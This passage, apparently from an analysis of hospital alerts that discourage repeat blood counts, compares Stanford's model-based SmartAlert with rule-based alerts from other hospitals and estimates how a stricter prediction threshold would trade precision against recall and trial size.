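The Massachusetts General alerts also became less frequent as doctors learned the rule. Alerts for daily orders fell from 1,001 in the first full month to an average of 612, and those for more frequent orders fell from 164 to about 56. Doctors can't learn a model's predictions the way they can learn a simple rule like "no daily differentials" and apply it without the alert, although they may learn from SmartAlert that most repeat counts are stable.

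| Alert | What triggers it | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartAlert, Stanford | Model predicts a stable count on a daily or more frequent order | Randomized, silent alert | 1.54 counts in 52 hours against 1.82 |
| A1c alert, UCLA | Repeat within 30 days | Randomized, no alert | Orders signed for 10% of patients against 65% |
| Duplicate-test reminder, Bates and colleagues | Repeat within an interval set for each test | Randomized, no reminder | 27% of redundant tests performed against 51% |
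| Blood-count alert, NYU | Two recent counts meet fixed limits | None | 37,000 of 193,000 flagged counts not ordered |
| Differential alert, Massachusetts General | Frequency of the order | Before and after | 32% fewer counts with differentials |

The table does not show that a model does worse than a rule, because the tests differ and ordering daily blood counts may be the hardest habit on the list to change. A useful comparison would run the NYU rule and the Stanford model on the same past orders and measure the PPV and recall of each. A rule that requires normal white cells and platelets would miss patients whose results are abnormal but steady, and predicting stability should help most with those patients. But if the rule reached 87 percent PPV with similar recall, a hospital could skip the model and the data feeds and monitoring it needs.

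### One threshold, two groups

The Stanford trial compared a displayed alert with a silent one at the same display threshold. It is good evidence that this alert reduces testing, but no group received a stricter or looser version, so the reduction can't be attributed to the high PPV. Doctors might have cancelled just as many tests after an alert with a PPV of 83 percent, which can be achieved without a model, and they might have cancelled more after one with a PPV of 95 percent. The trial also provides little evidence about fatigue, because 96 clinicians saw 213 alerts in the interim period, or about two each.

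The interim figures allow a rough estimate of the downside of a stricter threshold. They give only one point on the ROC curve, which does not determine the rest of it. But if the model's scores for stable and changed results form two bell curves of equal width, that point implies an AUROC of about 0.66. The other rows of this table are based on that assumption and a base rate of 83 percent.

| PPV | Recall | Changed results called stable | Predictions called stable |
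|---|---|---|---|
| 87% (measured) | 77% | 56% | 73% |
| 90% | 47% | 25% | 43% |
| 95% | 5% | 1% | 4% |

Raising PPV by three points would cut recall by almost two-fifths, but it would also more than halve the share of changes that the model wrongly called stable. The predictions excluded by the higher threshold, about 300 in every 1,000, would be right only 83 percent of the time, the same as with no model. A PPV target of 95 percent would leave almost no predictions to display.

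At the 90 percent setting, the alert would fire about 59 percent as often, so each alert would have to prevent about 0.47 blood counts instead of 0.28 to save as many tests. A third group in the trial could have tested whether doctors respond that much more strongly to the stricter alert. If they responded the same way to both, about 47 percent of patients would have another count within 28 hours with the looser alert and about 55 percent with the stricter one. Detecting that gap would take about 640 patients in each group. At the rate SmartAlert identified patients in its first three months, a trial with strict, loose and silent groups would last about ten months.
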